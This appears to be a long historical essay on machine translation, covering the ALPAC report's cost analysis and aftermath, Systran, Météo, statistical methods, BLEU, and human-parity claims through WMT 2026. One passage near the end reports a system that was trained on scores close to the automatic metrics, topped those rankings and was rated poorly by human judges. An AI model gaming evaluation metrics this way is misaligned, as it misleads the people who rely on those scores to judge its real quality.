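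The analysts read 11 million words in total, so the agency would have to translate that much only if each analyst read different documents. Every translation would then have one reader, and by the committee's own formula raw output would save the agency about $145,000 a year. If the analysts shared documents, the agency would translate less and so save less, but the extra reading time would still cost $8,800 a year. Even if all 50 read the same documents, raw output would cost the agency only about $5,700 a year more than human translation.

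The calculation for 175 readers makes more sense for a service that sends translations to many offices, as the Air Force did. But a copy sent to an office may not be read in full, and the committee had complained elsewhere in its report that agencies produced translations nobody read. It described a translated journal with a circulation of 200 as "close to providing individual service". If one recipient in ten read the whole document, 175 copies would mean 17.5 complete readings, the committee's break-even point.

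The committee also mentioned an estimate that the average translated document would interest 615 people in Air Force research. Interest in a document's subject is an even weaker sign that someone would read it.

In every row of the table, raw output was much cheaper than human translation for a single reader, while human translation was cheaper for 175 people who actually read the whole text. For a single reader, raw output would have stayed cheaper even if it had taken 18 times as long to read, or if overheads had more than doubled its cost. Only the times for the last passages in Pfafflin's experiment would change the result for 175 readers, by raising the break-even point to about 200. Even those times would not change it if readers had 1,350 words to read.

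For numbers in between, the answer depends on which reading test one trusts. The committee was therefore right that raw output was a poor choice for widely read documents, but it had not shown that most translations were widely read. It dismissed documents with fewer than 18 readers as probably too few to justify a computer centre.

### The case against post-editing

The argument against post-editing was stronger because it did not depend on the number of readers. The Air Force translated about 100,000 words a day, twice what the imaginary agency needed, so the committee halved the number of Air Force staff to estimate the agency's needs. It concluded that the agency would need 22 people, including 14 post-editors who knew Russian. It remarked that "one might as well hire a few more translators" and do without the machine.

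The agency would need 25 translators to do the work without a computer, compared with a staff of 22 using one. Only 14 of those 22 would need to know Russian, since the other eight would be typists and machine operators. The argument therefore relied on the committee's earlier finding that translators were plentiful. In a country with few translators from Russian, a system that needed 14 of them instead of 25 might have been attractive even if it saved no money.

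Post-edited machine output cost the Air Force $36.18 per 1,000 words, slightly less than the $40.09 for work by its own translators. Pierce had called the machine service "marginally cheaper" in his draft. But the Joint Publications Research Service charged $21.60, about 40 per cent less than post-edited output. The published report put the Service's price at "less than half", perhaps because someone compared its $16 per 1,000 English words with the Air Force's $36 per 1,000 Russian words. The true difference may have been larger than 40 per cent, since the Air Force's figure left out overheads.

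About $14 of the Air Force's $36 went on recomposition, the final assembly of text and figures. Despite this expense, when the Government Printing Office examined the ten documents that the science editors had ranked, it rated the printing of all four post-edited machine translations as poor. It rated four of the five from the Joint Publications Research Service as fair, although these may have been easier to print, because most of the illustrations were in the documents it rated poor.

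The Air Force's translations were expensive largely because of recomposition, a stage that had nothing to do with machine translation. Without it, post-edited output would have cost about $22 per 1,000 words, almost the same as the Joint Publications Research Service charged for a finished translation.

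## After the report: funding, objections and the systems that survived

After the ALPAC report, the National Science Foundation told its machine translation grantees that it would not renew their grants. It also moved responsibility for the field from its science information office to its social science division. Roberts and Zarechnak (1974) wrote in *Mechanical Translation*, "Thus ended an era." Roberts had been ALPAC's executive secretary, and Zarechnak had designed the analysis in the Georgetown system. But several of the best-known American projects had ended before the committee reported, and the Air Force, the largest sponsor, went on paying for machine translation.

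| Project | What happened | Year |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | Ended | 1962 |
| University of Michigan | Ended | 1962 |
| Georgetown | Funding ended | 1963 |
| Harvard | Ended | 1964 |
| MIT | Yngve left for the University of Chicago | 1965 |
| Bunker-Ramo | Garvin's group never finished its new system | After 1966 |
| Wayne State University | Ended | 1972 |
| University of Texas | Ended, then resumed in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens | 1975 |

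Most of these dates come from Hutchins. The entries for MIT and Bunker-Ramo come from the recollections that Vasconcellos collected in 1997.

### What the sponsors did

ALPAC's table of government spending stops in 1965, so the best guide to the following years is the number of projects. One research directory listed 43 machine translation projects in 1966 and 29 in 1969. In 1964 the National Science Foundation alone had supported work at nine institutions. By the autumn of 1970, according to Roberts and Zarechnak, the whole federal government supported five projects. Texas was working on German, Berkeley on Chinese and Wayne State on Russian. The company Logos was developing an English-Vietnamese system, and another, Latsec, was working on Russian for the Air Force.

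These counts probably exaggerate the loss. Roberts and Zarechnak recalled that linguists had once described almost any research as machine translation to improve their chances of a grant. One such project had a vocabulary of 25 punched cards. After 1966 the name became a handicap, and some of the same work continued as computational linguistics. The University of Pennsylvania's project, for example, had its grant renewed for two years under the new name.

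In March 1967 Titus reported that the foundation had renewed some projects and expected new proposals from researchers who had not known it paid for computational linguistics. He reported no new money on the scale Pierce had proposed, nor any of the large centres.

The other sponsors changed less at first. The Air Force still funded research at five organisations and wanted machine translation from Russian, Chinese and German. The Army noticed little effect, and the Navy was considering cuts mainly because Congress wanted it to do less research. But a Defense Department spokesman told Titus that press coverage had created "a climate of opinion" in which officials found machine translation hard to justify to their superiors. Nelson's article in *Science*, for example, had begun, "Man, plain untransistorized man, has scored a victory".

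### Objections to the report

In January 1967 government research administrators met in Washington to discuss the report's effects. They complained that its information was out of date. The newest Air Force material it cited was from November 1964, two years before publication, and they said the Air Force had kept improving its system since then. Friedrich Krollmann, who directed the translation service of the West German armed forces, made a similar complaint. He had no obvious grievance, since ALPAC had praised his service's computer glossaries. His comments appear in a survey by Josselson (1971), who ran the project at Wayne State and so had an interest in the matter.

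A small test suggests that newer samples would not have helped much. Sinaiko (1971), in *Translation by Computer*, compared two machine translations of a 1,680-word English paper that a translator had put into Russian. The Air Force's system translated it back into English in 1964, and its replacement, Systran, did so in 1971. The old system left 1.2 per cent of the words untranslated and printed several meanings for 6.3 per cent, a total of 7.5 per cent. Systran's figures were 2.3 and 5.3 per cent, a total of 7.6 per cent. Sinaiko did not count wrong words or bad grammar, so the quality may have improved in those respects. But if a new system made so little difference to the faults he counted, two years of adjustments to the old one probably had not greatly improved it.

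Krollmann also argued that ALPAC had compared two products with different purposes, since raw machine output gives a reader the essential information and a human translator supplies a full translation. This objection was stronger, and a British trial supported it. The National Physical Laboratory asked 34 people to judge raw translations of 19 Russian papers on a scale from 8 ("fully adequate") to 0 ("useless"). Josselson paraphrases the majority verdict as "mostly good enough, with a few obscurities". The laboratory still ended its machine translation research soon afterwards.

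The harshest critic was Zbigniew Pankowicz, who directed the Air Force's machine translation programme at its research centre in Rome, New York. In a memorandum that he described as his personal opinion, he accused the committee of hostility and poor analysis, and of using obsolete figures and distorted cost estimates. He also accused it of concealing favourable data and leaving out the views of experts who disagreed. But some of the mistakes in the committee's cost appendix favoured machine translation, which makes deliberate distortion less likely.

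Pankowicz had better grounds to complain about the conclusions. Josselson reports that the consultants Arthur D. Little, who evaluated the Air Force's service in 1965, found the system "technically and economically feasible" and recommended that it continue. ALPAC had used their study. The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the consultants were judging a service that the Air Force had already built, whereas ALPAC was advising on whether to pay for more research.

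A Soviet information science journal conceded that ALPAC's findings might hold for the United States but denied that they applied to the Soviet Union. It suggested that a Soviet committee make its own study. Piotrowski recalled that American opinion carried great authority in Moscow. Soviet officials may have deferred to ALPAC, but some Soviet specialists publicly disagreed with it.

In the United States, Winfred Lehmann of the University of Texas compared machine translation to a heart pump. If a new pump failed at first, he said, biologists would keep experimenting rather than retreat to theory. The comparison did not address ALPAC's main argument, that the government already had a good alternative in human translators. Ross Macdonald of Georgetown told Titus that "freely usable" machine translation could be available in four or five years, about the same delay Dostert had predicted in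 1954. This assumed that a group as advanced as Macdonald's received $150,000 a year, a quarter of what Pierce wanted for each of his centres.

### How much of the decline ALPAC caused

The decline began before the report. Government spending fell by more than half in fiscal 1965, and four of the university projects had already ended or lost their funding. The committee was meeting by then, so some agencies may have been waiting for its advice, but they had asked for that advice because they were dissatisfied.

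Some researchers had also reached the limits of what they knew how to do. Yngve recalled that his group's grammars could produce a wide variety of sentences but that the remaining problems resisted solution. "We felt overwhelmed," he wrote. Similarly, Kay (1969) wrote in *Computational Linguistics at Rand* that the Rand Corporation had abandoned machine translation as an immediate goal because too little was known about the methods it required. Commercial interest was fading too. The Itek Corporation, whose plans Gilbert King had described to the committee, opened a translation centre in New York and closed it within a few months.

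The clearest effect of the ALPAC report was that the National Science Foundation withdrew its grants. Christine Montgomery, who worked with Garvin at Bunker-Ramo, also blamed the report for the loss of a partly built system that separated analysis of the Russian from production of the English. The damage to the field's reputation is harder to measure but may have lasted longer. Hutchins writes that for years an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". Roberts and Zarechnak were surprised that other countries cut their research or considered doing so, even though ALPAC's findings applied only to English-speaking countries.

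The report therefore deepened a decline that had already begun and slowed the recovery. The committee had wanted to support science, but its report led the civilian agency that had paid for much of the science to withdraw, while the Air Force continued to pay for a practical system.

### Systran

That system, Systran, was the work of Peter Toma, who had left Hungary after the Second World War (Pigott 1993). In Vasconcellos's collection, Toma recalls that in 1956 he was an assistant in the physics department of the California Institute of Technology. When the department bought a computer, he volunteered to look after it at night so that he could type in Russian and experiment with translation. A newspaper soon overstated what he had achieved. He joined Georgetown in March 1958 and programmed Zarechnak's general analysis.

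In 1961 Toma moved to a Los Angeles company, Computer Concepts, and wrote two new systems. ALPAC printed a sample from the company, and Toma says the committee obtained his output "surreptitiously" while he was abroad. On a flight to Germany in 1964, he read a manual for IBM's new 360 computers and decided to design another system for them. The German Science Foundation asked ten linguists and ten computer specialists to examine his plans, then gave him a grant. He returned to California at the end of 1965 and obtained money from Pankowicz's centre, so Systran began while ALPAC was still preparing its report.

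Toma divided the system into reusable parts. One program analysed the source language, another produced the target language, and the dictionary programs were the same for every pair of languages. According to Toma (1976), when his company added a trial version for Chinese, it had to develop only new rules for analysing Chinese and could keep the program that produced English. This reduced the programming, but each new pair still needed its own dictionary translations. Linguists wrote their rules in a special language, much as Brown had arranged at Georgetown.

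Toma dates Systran's installation at the Foreign Technology Division to January 1969. The system replaced the Mark II in 1970, and he recalls that it was ten times faster and translated "much better". The extra speed cannot have saved readers much time, because computing had never been the main cause of delay. Sinaiko's test does not support the claim about quality. An editor changed about 35 per cent of the words in Systran's version and altered every one of its roughly 80 sentences. Editors worked at about 400 words an hour (Sinaiko does not specify whether Russian or English), while translators managed about 450 without the machine.

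An undated paper released by the CIA lists three requirements for a machine translation system to be useful for intelligence work: it had to deliver translations sooner, make up for a lack of human translators and compete with human translation. Systran with post-editing did not yet compete by Sinaiko's figures, but he tested it early and on one short text. According to Toma, Kozilik and Perwin in *Optimization of SYSTRAN System*, a contract for improvements had begun only in October 1970, and further yearly contracts ran until 1973. During this time Toma's company added categories of meaning and more information for choosing between the senses of a word.

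NASA then paid for an English-Russian version of Systran for the joint Apollo-Soyuz flight of 1975. Toma demonstrated the system in Europe that year, and the European Commission gave him a contract in 1976. The European institutions had started with four official languages, and the volume of documents soon grew, as Loll Rolling recalled in a later account of the Commission's decision. ALPAC had not studied this kind of need. The Commission had to produce its official documents in every official language, whereas a Washington office that received too many Russian articles could ask whether anyone read them.

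In *SYSTRAN's Contribution to Mankind* (Toma, 1986), Toma wrote that he had seen language barriers hinder peace during the war and wanted to remove them. Systran was rougher and more limited than he had hoped, but two large organisations paid for years of its development, which is evidence that it was useful, though not that its translations were good.

### Weather bulletins in French

A group at the University of Montreal, which had begun research in 1965, took a different approach and looked for texts that a machine could translate without editing. By 1973 it had an experimental English-French system for general text, but the grammar needed so many rules that no computer could hold the whole program in its working memory. Kittredge (1981), in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada*, explains that the group therefore decided to begin with a specialised kind of writing.

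The idea of using weather forecasts came from one of the government translators who translated them. The translators had 30 minutes for each bulletin and found the work so repetitive that few stayed longer than six months. Thouin (1982) records in *The METEO System* that the government commissioned a system called Météo in 1975 and began using it on 25 May 1977. At first it translated bulletins from Halifax and Toronto, and a year later from the whole country.

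A typical bulletin contains sentences such as "Rain occasionally mixed with sleet today changing to snow this evening", which has no main verb. Almost every sentence belongs to one of five types. The most important type must include the weather and can add a change in it, a place and a time. For example, "Fog along the coast this evening" includes the weather, a place and a time.

Météo first looked up each word in a dictionary, which gave its part of speech and a narrower class, such as precipitation or a period of time. The program then tried to combine the words into the parts of a known sentence type. If it succeeded, it had a complete structure with the French words in place. It then put the words into French order and added the right endings.

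If a word was missing from Météo's dictionary or a sentence did not fit a known pattern, the program sent the whole English sentence to a translator's screen, without a partial translation or a list of alternatives. This avoided the misleading guesses that Bar-Hillel had feared and the tedious choices that post-editors had complained about. Météo could not analyse one bulletin's warning that "persons in or near this area should be on the lookout" for severe weather, so a person translated it. Rules for such warnings would have made the program much larger, and less than one per cent of a typical text departed from the usual style. Most of the rejected sentences had faulty punctuation or layout.

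Weather bulletins used even narrower language than the brain surgery papers Oswald had studied for his micro-glossaries. Their grammar was limited as well as their vocabulary, and enough of them arrived every day to justify the work of writing a dictionary and rules.

Thouin, whose company maintained the system, reported that the weather translators had to handle 18,000 words a day. About 11,000 of these went to Météo, which translated 80 per cent of them without help. That is 8,800 words a day, or about 3.2 million a year, which fits his yearly figure of three to three and a half million. Kittredge gives 30,000 words a day, but Thouin's figures are probably more reliable for this period because they agree with each other. The volume had grown to 8.5 million words a year by 1984, and Langlais, Leplus and colleagues (2005) report that Météo's successors translated up to 45,000 words a day.

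The computing cost three or four Canadian cents a word, a fraction of the cost of human translation. The government could extend the French service across Canada without hiring more translators, and its existing translators began to stay for years. Météo did what its designers had promised, which was only to translate weather bulletins. One weakness was that translators could not reread or correct the sentences that the program had accepted. Kittredge mentions occasional spot checks, but Thouin thought it "unwise, to say the least" for people to give up this control.

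### Why the aircraft manuals were harder

The Montreal group started a second project in 1976, before Météo was in service, to translate aircraft maintenance manuals. The manuals for a single aircraft ran to 90 million words. Only four translators were qualified to work on them, and Kittredge wrote that the aircraft might be obsolete before they finished.

Technical manuals have a specialised vocabulary too, but their grammar is much less restricted. In "Remove dust cap and drain plug", "drain" can be a verb or part of the name of a plug. To choose correctly, the program needed the information that plugs are not drained. It also had to analyse long strings of nouns, such as "wing fold logic tree diagram". *TAUM-AVIATION* (Isabelle and Bourbeau, 1985) describes a problem that the program could not solve. French has several words for "valve", depending on the type. If "this valve" follows a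 sentence about a "bypass valve", its translation depends on that earlier sentence, but the program translated each sentence separately.

As with Météo, the designers preferred to reject a difficult sentence rather than produce a bad translation. By 1981 the program still gave no translation for between 20 and 40 per cent of sentences, and the rest usually needed revision. An independent evaluation in 1980 found that the raw output was about 80 per cent as good as a human first draft. After revision the two were of similar quality, but the machine translation cost more. These are the costs in Canadian cents per word:

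| Task | With the machine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and typing the text | 1.4 | – |
| Translation | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| Revision by a person | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Transcription and proofreading | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **18.3** | **14.5** |

The whole difference of 3.8 cents came from revision, because revisers needed longer for the machine's drafts than for a translator's. Revisers were also paid much more than translators, so the machine replaced cheap work with expensive work. It still halved the total human time, which might have mattered more than the price when only four people were qualified.

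The evaluator thought the system would need to translate at least six million words a year to pay for itself. The prototype covered only hydraulics, and its dictionary had about 4,000 English entries. To find enough work, the group would have had to extend the system to other parts of the aircraft, and Kittredge estimated that a thousand new entries could take a specialist several months. When the group tried the program on electronics, the grammar worked at least as well as before, but the restrictions on meaning that the group had written for hydraulics hurt more than they helped.

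The government stopped paying, and the group disbanded. Isabelle and Bourbeau, who had worked on the system, maintained that more than 70 per cent of its failures had known solutions and that one person could correct most of these in a year. They may have been right about the errors in the tests, but correcting them would not have paid for the dictionaries that the system needed for other subjects. Météo's success had depended on a kind of text that very few others closely resemble.

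### The fear of another ALPAC

Nagao (1989) writes that reports of Météo's success in 1977, together with European plans for a large project, prompted Japan to move beyond basic research. By the early 1980s the European Community, France and Japan were funding large programmes, and some researchers worried that they were about to repeat the 1960s.

Margaret King, who worked at a research institute in Geneva, organised a conference discussion of this worry. In her paper for it, *When Is the Next ALPAC Report Due?* (King, 1984), she wrote that some people saw strong parallels with the years before ALPAC and expected a second failure. Others thought that better linguistics, better computers and more realistic expectations justified "cautious optimism". King did not choose between them. The wider range of funders favoured the optimists. In the 1960s three agencies of one government had paid for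 most of the American work, so a single committee could do great damage. By 1984 the money came from several governments and from companies that needed translations themselves.

Japan's electronics industry association, JEIDA, answered ALPAC point by point in *A Japanese View of Machine Translation* (1989). It concluded that the American report had wrongly forecast both the demand for translation and the progress of the technology. It also criticised ALPAC for saying almost nothing about how people might use machine translation. But it agreed that the field needed basic research and better methods of evaluation. The association was not neutral, since it listed fifteen companies developing translation systems in Japan.

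Its strongest evidence concerned demand. ALPAC had studied an English-speaking government that wanted to read Russian, but Japanese companies needed to sell abroad, and nearly half of Japan's translation was from Japanese into English. Much of the work was manuals and product catalogues. The association estimated the market at 800 billion yen a year, about $6 billion. The English text also gives the volume as 18 to 23 billion pages, which must be a mistake, because even 18 billion pages would have cost more than 45 trillion yen at the average prices it reports.

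The prices it found were less favourable to machine translation than its conclusions. For a page of English into Japanese, a human translator charged 2,550 yen, raw machine output cost 180 yen, and a machine translation service that included post-editing charged 2,100 yen. For Japanese into English, the three prices were 3,600, 360 and 2,700 yen. Raw output cost a tenth of the human price or less, but post-edited output cost only 18 to 25 per cent less than human translation.

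## Promises and tests since the 1980s

Systran, Météo and most of the other systems of the 1980s were rule-based, with dictionaries and grammar rules written by people. In 1988 a group at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights described a system that had neither. It used statistical translation, basing its choices on estimates from a large collection of existing translations, the debates of the Canadian parliament in English and French.

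### Counting words in parliament

The program's data matched each English sentence with a French one, but did not show which words went together. The program worked this out by repeated counting. If it has only two pairs, *la porte* with "the door" and *la clé* with "the key", it first splits each French word equally between the two English words in its pair. "The" then has two halves of *la*, half of *porte* and half of *clé*, so *porte* makes up 25 per cent of its total, compared with 50 per cent for "door". In the next round the program splits *porte* in proportion to these figures, so two-thirds of it goes to "door". Further rounds push that share towards 100 per cent.

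To translate a French sentence, the program searched for the English sentence with the highest product of two probabilities. One was the probability that the English sentence would produce the French one, estimated from the paired texts. The other was the probability of the English sentence itself, estimated from counts of neighbouring words in English. "Door the" and "the door" account for *la porte* about equally well, but only "the door" is common in English. This resembled Weaver's idea of a Russian article as English in code, and the mathematics came from the same Shannon theory.

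The counts also reflected how members of parliament speak. Brown and colleagues (1990) report in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* that the program gave *bravo* a 99 per cent chance as the French for "hear", because members shout "Hear, hear!" In a test on 73 new sentences with a small vocabulary, 48 per cent of the translations were acceptable and 37 per cent were ungrammatical. Correcting all the translations took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 for typing them from scratch. The group estimated a saving of about 60 per cent, but keystrokes don't include the time an editor spends reading and comparing.

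Many specialists were hostile. In a review that the group later made public, a reviewer for a 1988 conference in Budapest wrote that Weaver had already had the idea and that everyone had recognised it as mistaken by 1950. The reviewer added, "The crude force of computers is not science." The conference accepted the paper anyway. The reviewer was wrong about 1950, when Kaplan's small statistical study had been encouraging and no computer could hold enough text for a real test. Pierre Isabelle, who had worked on the Montreal aircraft manuals, remembered listeners at another talk in 1988 shaking their heads in disbelief (quoted in Way, 2009, *A Critique of Statistical Machine Translation*).

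### The defence agency's comparisons

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for long-range research for the US armed forces, was more receptive. In the early 1990s it funded IBM's system, now called Candide, and two others that translated from Spanish and Japanese. Between 1992 and 1994 it tested them against commercial systems and human translators.

Panels of English speakers scored the translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and adequacy. For fluency, they judged whether the English read well, without seeing any other version. For adequacy, they read a piece of an expert's translation and judged how much of its meaning the machine's version contained. The adequacy question reversed Carroll's fidelity question, and neither required the judges to know the source language.

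Berger and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, give the results for French, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Translation | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Candide, corrected by a person | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.850 |
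| Human translation | – | 0.833 | – | 0.840 |

Candide produced better English than Systran but preserved less of the meaning, the combination Bar-Hillel had warned about. A single quality score would have hidden this difference. Once corrected, Candide's output was as good as human translation and took 63 to 69 per cent of the time. This was an advance on ALPAC's trial, in which post-editing had saved no time on average, though the savings were measured with the developers' own correction tool on one pair of closely related languages.

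### Did shared tests answer Pierce?

Computational linguists Mark Liberman and Kenneth Church credit Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, with a more general solution to the problem of exaggerated promises. From the mid-1980s, DARPA-funded speech recognition groups received the same training data and ran their programs on the same unseen test material. NIST, the US standards agency, acted as a neutral body and scored the results by a measure agreed in advance. The groups then explained their methods to one another.

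Liberman (2010), in an obituary of IBM's Frederick Jelinek, presents Wayne's rules as an answer to Pierce. In *Whither Speech Recognition?* (1969), a letter to an acoustics journal, Pierce had complained of glamour and deceit in speech recognition and written of the field's typical project, "No simple, clear, sure knowledge is gained." Under Wayne's rules, a sponsor no longer had to trust a demonstration. Church (2018), in *A Tribute to Charles Wayne*, also credits Wayne with reviving funding after Pierce's criticism had dried it up.

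The documents support this better for speech than for translation, since Pierce's letter was about speech recognition. His committee opposed machine translation partly because it saw no need for it, and no test of quality could answer that objection. The committee had also asked for better ways to measure translations, so DARPA was following its advice in this respect. Translation research also had funding before Wayne arrived, since the Air Force and then the European Commission paid for Systran.

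DARPA's translation tests of the early 1990s also lacked part of the method. The three projects translated from different languages and did not share training data. Human panels scored the translations, which was too slow and expensive for everyday use. NIST began regular tests of translation from Chinese and Arabic in 2001, and a cheap automatic scoring method followed almost immediately.

### BLEU

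Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), also at IBM, proposed the BLEU score, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches one or more human translations, called references. A program calculates what share of the machine's words also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. If the machine's translation has *c* words and the reference is longer, with *r* words, the program also multiplies the result by e^(1 − r/c). This lowers the score, so a system cannot gain by leaving out the difficult parts.

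Suppose the French is *La boîte était dans le parc*, where *parc* means a playpen but can also mean a park. The reference is "The box was in the playpen." These are the scores of two possible translations, both six words long like the reference:

| Translation | Single words | Runs of two | Runs of three | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box was in the park | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.76 |
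| The box was inside the playpen | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0/3 | 0 |

The wrong translation gets a high score, and the correct one scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. The designers knew single sentences would give such results. They meant the program to add up the matches over a whole test set, where they expected such errors to even out.

The evidence for BLEU was a comparison of five translations of Chinese news, three by machines and two by people. BLEU ranked them in the same order as human judges did, and its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of judges who knew only English. But the five differed widely in quality, which made them easy to rank. The scores also had no meaning on their own, since they depended on the number of reference translations. One human translator's work got 0.26 with two references and 0.35 with four.

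Researchers could now test a change to a program in minutes, and BLEU became the usual measure of progress. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) showed that it could mislead. In NIST's 2005 test for Arabic, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. People had helped to produce that entry and had presumably chosen good wording that was not in the references. BLEU also greatly underrated Systran, a rule-based system, compared with statistical systems. Developers commonly adjusted statistical systems to raise their BLEU scores, an advantage Systran did not have.

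Comparing machine output with a reference translation became less reliable as systems improved. When most output was bad, resemblance to any competent translation was a good sign. Once systems produced mostly correct sentences, many of the remaining differences from the reference were legitimate choices. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison as misleading now that the gap between human and machine quality has shrunk.

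### The claim of human parity

By 2018, neural networks had largely replaced statistical systems. These networks also learn from paired texts, but they process the whole sentence before choosing each word and produce much smoother output. That March, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*.

Microsoft's researchers defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers hired online scored single sentences from the previous year's Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual test. The best system and a new professional translation scored less than one point apart on a 100-point scale. This was a much better test than the 1954 demonstration because Microsoft had not written the sentences, it published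 its output, and the paper limited its claim to this kind of news.

Because the output was public, others could check it. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, sometimes one sentence at a time and sometimes as whole articles. These were their choices, in per cent:

| Question | Unit | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
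|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more accurate? | Sentence | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| Which is more accurate? | Article | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Which is better English? | Sentence | 32 | 17 | 51 |
| Which is better English? | Article | 22 | 29 | 50 |

The machine was about as accurate as human translators on single sentences but less accurate on whole articles. One reason was inconsistency. In an article about a service for asking drivers to move their cars, the machine gave the service several names, including "WeChat Move" and "Twitter Move Car". Each sentence might be acceptable by itself, but a reader of the whole article would be confused. The machine translated each sentence separately, as did the Montreal system that had trouble with "valve".

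Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another fault in the test. Half of its Chinese sentences were translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and is easier to turn back into English than text originally written in Chinese. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation was significantly better. They also found that professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than non-experts did.

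Microsoft's result was therefore correct by its own definition of parity, but that definition depended on who the judges were and how much they read. A test with few or careless judges is also more likely to find no significant difference, which makes parity easier to claim.

### Experts mark the errors

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues applied the same criticism to WMT itself. They had professional translators mark every error in whole documents translated by the top 2020 systems for English to German and Chinese to English. Each major error usually counted for five points and each minor error for one, and the score was the total. The ALPAC report had counted corrections without weighting them by severity.

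The experts' ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers'. The crowd workers had rated some systems as equal to or better than human translators, whereas the experts clearly preferred the human translations. Some newer automatic scores, produced by neural networks trained on human judgments, matched the experts' ratings more closely than the crowd workers' ratings did.

*Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports that crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that depart from the reference and to favour literal machine output. They may mistake literalness for accuracy, since good translators often restructure sentences and a hurried judge can take this for an error.

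Even when experts marked the errors, human translations did not rank first for long. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reviewed WMT's later error counts and found that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. In Spanish, seven systems ranked above it. Depending on the language pair, 19 to 87 per cent of the reference passages contained at least one marked error, which weakens every score that treats the reference as the right answer.

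### Where quality stands

The fullest recent results are those of Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The organisers deliberately selected difficult news, social media posts and speech. Judges, many of them professional translators, saw the passages in their documents, marked errors as major or minor, and in most languages then gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. Agencies supplied a professional translation for 15 of the 16 language pairs, and the judges scored it like any other entry. These are the average scores for the 13 pairs on the 100-point scale:

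| Translation | Human reference | Best system | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 9.9 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 4.3 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 3.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | −0.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | −2.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | −2.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | −3.0 |
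| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | −4.2 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | −5.5 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | −6.3 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | −7.9 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | −12.9 |

In the other two pairs, which were judged by weighted error counts, the human translation won from Japanese to Chinese and tied with two systems from English to Korean. In total, it came first or joint first in six of 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was the best machine overall, coming first or joint first among the systems in 14 of the 16 pairs.

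Some of the results that favor machines are less certain than the table suggests. A single annotator judged Czech to German, and another judged English to Czech. The two annotators for Ukrainian averaged 0.3 seconds per English word, or 200 words a minute. That is an ordinary speed for reading the English alone, and it leaves no time to read the Ukrainian or mark errors. The result for Serbian is more certain, because a researcher marked 40 documents again and still found Gemini's translations clearly better than the human ones.

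The reference translations were also ordinary agency work, and Kocmi and colleagues note that they may not have received the revision that a published or legally certified translation would. A system that beats them is not necessarily better than the best translators. But Bar-Hillel's standard was an average qualified translator, and on these texts the best systems now meet it in several major languages.

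Quality also varied with the kind of text. Speech was hardest, partly because many systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. The best system for Estonian scored 97 on fiction and 71 on speech. Fiction got the highest marks overall, but this does not show that machines are good literary translators, because the English sample was two chapters of one amateur story that the organisers had not selected for difficulty, and marking errors does not penalise prose that is correct but flat.

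In less widely used languages, some output was unusable. Systems asked to translate into Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, often produced Swahili, and many wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. The near-tie for Maasai is weak evidence of parity, because even the human translation scored below 10 and the annotators hardly agreed.

The 2025 test also showed an old problem with automatic scores, which can favor a system whose translations people rate poorly. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges gave it 63 for Icelandic, 24 points below the human translation, and 3 for Egyptian Arabic. Its developers had trained it with scores closely related to those used in the ranking, so it had learned to produce translations that scored well automatically.

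*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the 2026 rankings from WMT's published human judgments. The group had also entered the competition. Human translation from scratch came first of 44 entries. Machine output corrected by people came eighth if every passage counted equally, but second if every document did. The second method gives much more weight to speech, where the human entries had their largest advantage over the group's machine translations. In some comparisons on software and news, the group found its machine translations indistinguishable from human work.

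Human translators took first place in 2026, but this does not mean that they regained the lead everywhere, because only six of the 16 language pairs the group studied had human entries. Those six included Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, where people had also won in 2025. In Kim, Park and Kim's *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), however, an automatic judge gave corrected machine output the best average rank and placed human translation from scratch in the middle of the table.

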